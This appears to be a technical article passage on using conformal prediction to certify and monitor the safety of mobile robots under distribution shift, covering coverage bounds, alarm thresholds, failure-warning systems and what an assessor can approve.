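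For these settings, the average coverage over T steps is at least 0.9 − 21/T, whatever the shift. This lower bound is 79.5 percent for 200 steps and 89 percent for 2,100 steps. In the tests, coverage stayed within the theoretical limits around 90 percent under both nominal and shifted conditions. However, an average can hide a dangerous pattern, since a robot that predicts accurately in nine hallways and fails at every staircase may still meet the bound.

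The bound can also become infinite, which makes it useless. With the settings above, this would happen after 23 misses in a row, which would push the failure level below zero. In the crowd-navigation tests of *CoCoNav* (2026), an adaptive method repeatedly reached an infinite bound after a shift. Two methods that kept the bound finite succeeded in every run of one comparison.

To avoid very wide bounds, Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor on cases with large errors and keep the old versions for familiar situations. With five lidar beams missing, this raised the share of dangerous situations that triggered an alarm from 56 to 94 percent, but lowered the share of alarms that were justified from 92 to 76 percent. On the race track with up to five other vehicles, the monitor detected 98 percent of dangerous situations, but 41 percent of its alarms were false.

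The faults affected the inputs to the cars' controllers, but Lin and colleagues assumed that the monitor had the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. A real monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the controller may be wrong in the same way.

### What an assessor can sign off

An assessor can approve a specific claim, such as "in at least 90 percent of delivery rounds, the robot's position stays within 0.4 meters of its prediction at every step", but the wording has to match the method. A guarantee based on whole rounds supports this claim, while adaptive conformal prediction supports only a claim about how often the bound holds on average over many steps. Neither limits how large the error can be when the bound fails.

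The approval should also list the conditions it covers in checkable terms, such as a minimum floor friction, a maximum load, working wheels and a particular software version. A condition such as "a total variation distance of at most 0.05" is hard to check because, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the probability densities. Changing the policy or safety margin requires new calibration because either change can affect the data.

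The robot must monitor whether it is still within those conditions. Direct measurements, such as a braking test at the start of each round, detect changes fastest. Counting violations of the bound takes longer but can reveal changes that nobody listed. If coverage is still 90 percent, ten or more violations in 50 independent rounds occur only about 2.5 percent of the time, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. A fall in coverage to 60 percent would almost always trigger this alarm, but a fall to 85 percent would trigger it only 21 percent of the time. Detecting the smaller fall reliably would take more than 300 rounds.

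Unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous. When Lin and colleagues changed the mass of a pole that a simulated cart had to balance, the controller still kept it upright on average. A robot that stopped at every unusual reading would interrupt many safe rounds, so a second monitor should predict safety violations.

Feldman and colleagues built a warning system from recorded failures. It raises an alarm when a robot's state is close enough to one in which an earlier run became unsafe. A simulated quadcopter flying among unknown obstacles crashed in 52 percent of flights without the system. Using 25 recorded crashes, the researchers set the permitted rate of missed warnings to 20 percent, which limits crashes without warning to about 10 percent of flights. None of 50 test flights with the system ended in a collision. The guarantee covers only failures from the same policy in similar conditions,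 so the system may not warn of a new kind of failure.

The approval should specify what the robot does after an alarm or when its planner finds no acceptable path. Feldman and colleagues suggest hovering, handing control to a person or returning to states that were safe before. The delivery robot could slow down, take a longer route or stop and call for help. Its response must also work outside the approved conditions, such as on an oily floor.

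For severe accidents, a 90 percent guarantee is too weak, and stronger ones are difficult to support. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that its robot narrowly missed a 99 percent target because the network that estimated the safety margin was imperfect. A 99.9 percent guarantee needs at least 999 calibration rounds, and its robust form tolerates only shifts below 0.001. Near stairs, the assessor should therefore require a physical safeguard, such as a barrier or a speed limit low enough for the robot to stop on the slipperiest floor it could encounter.
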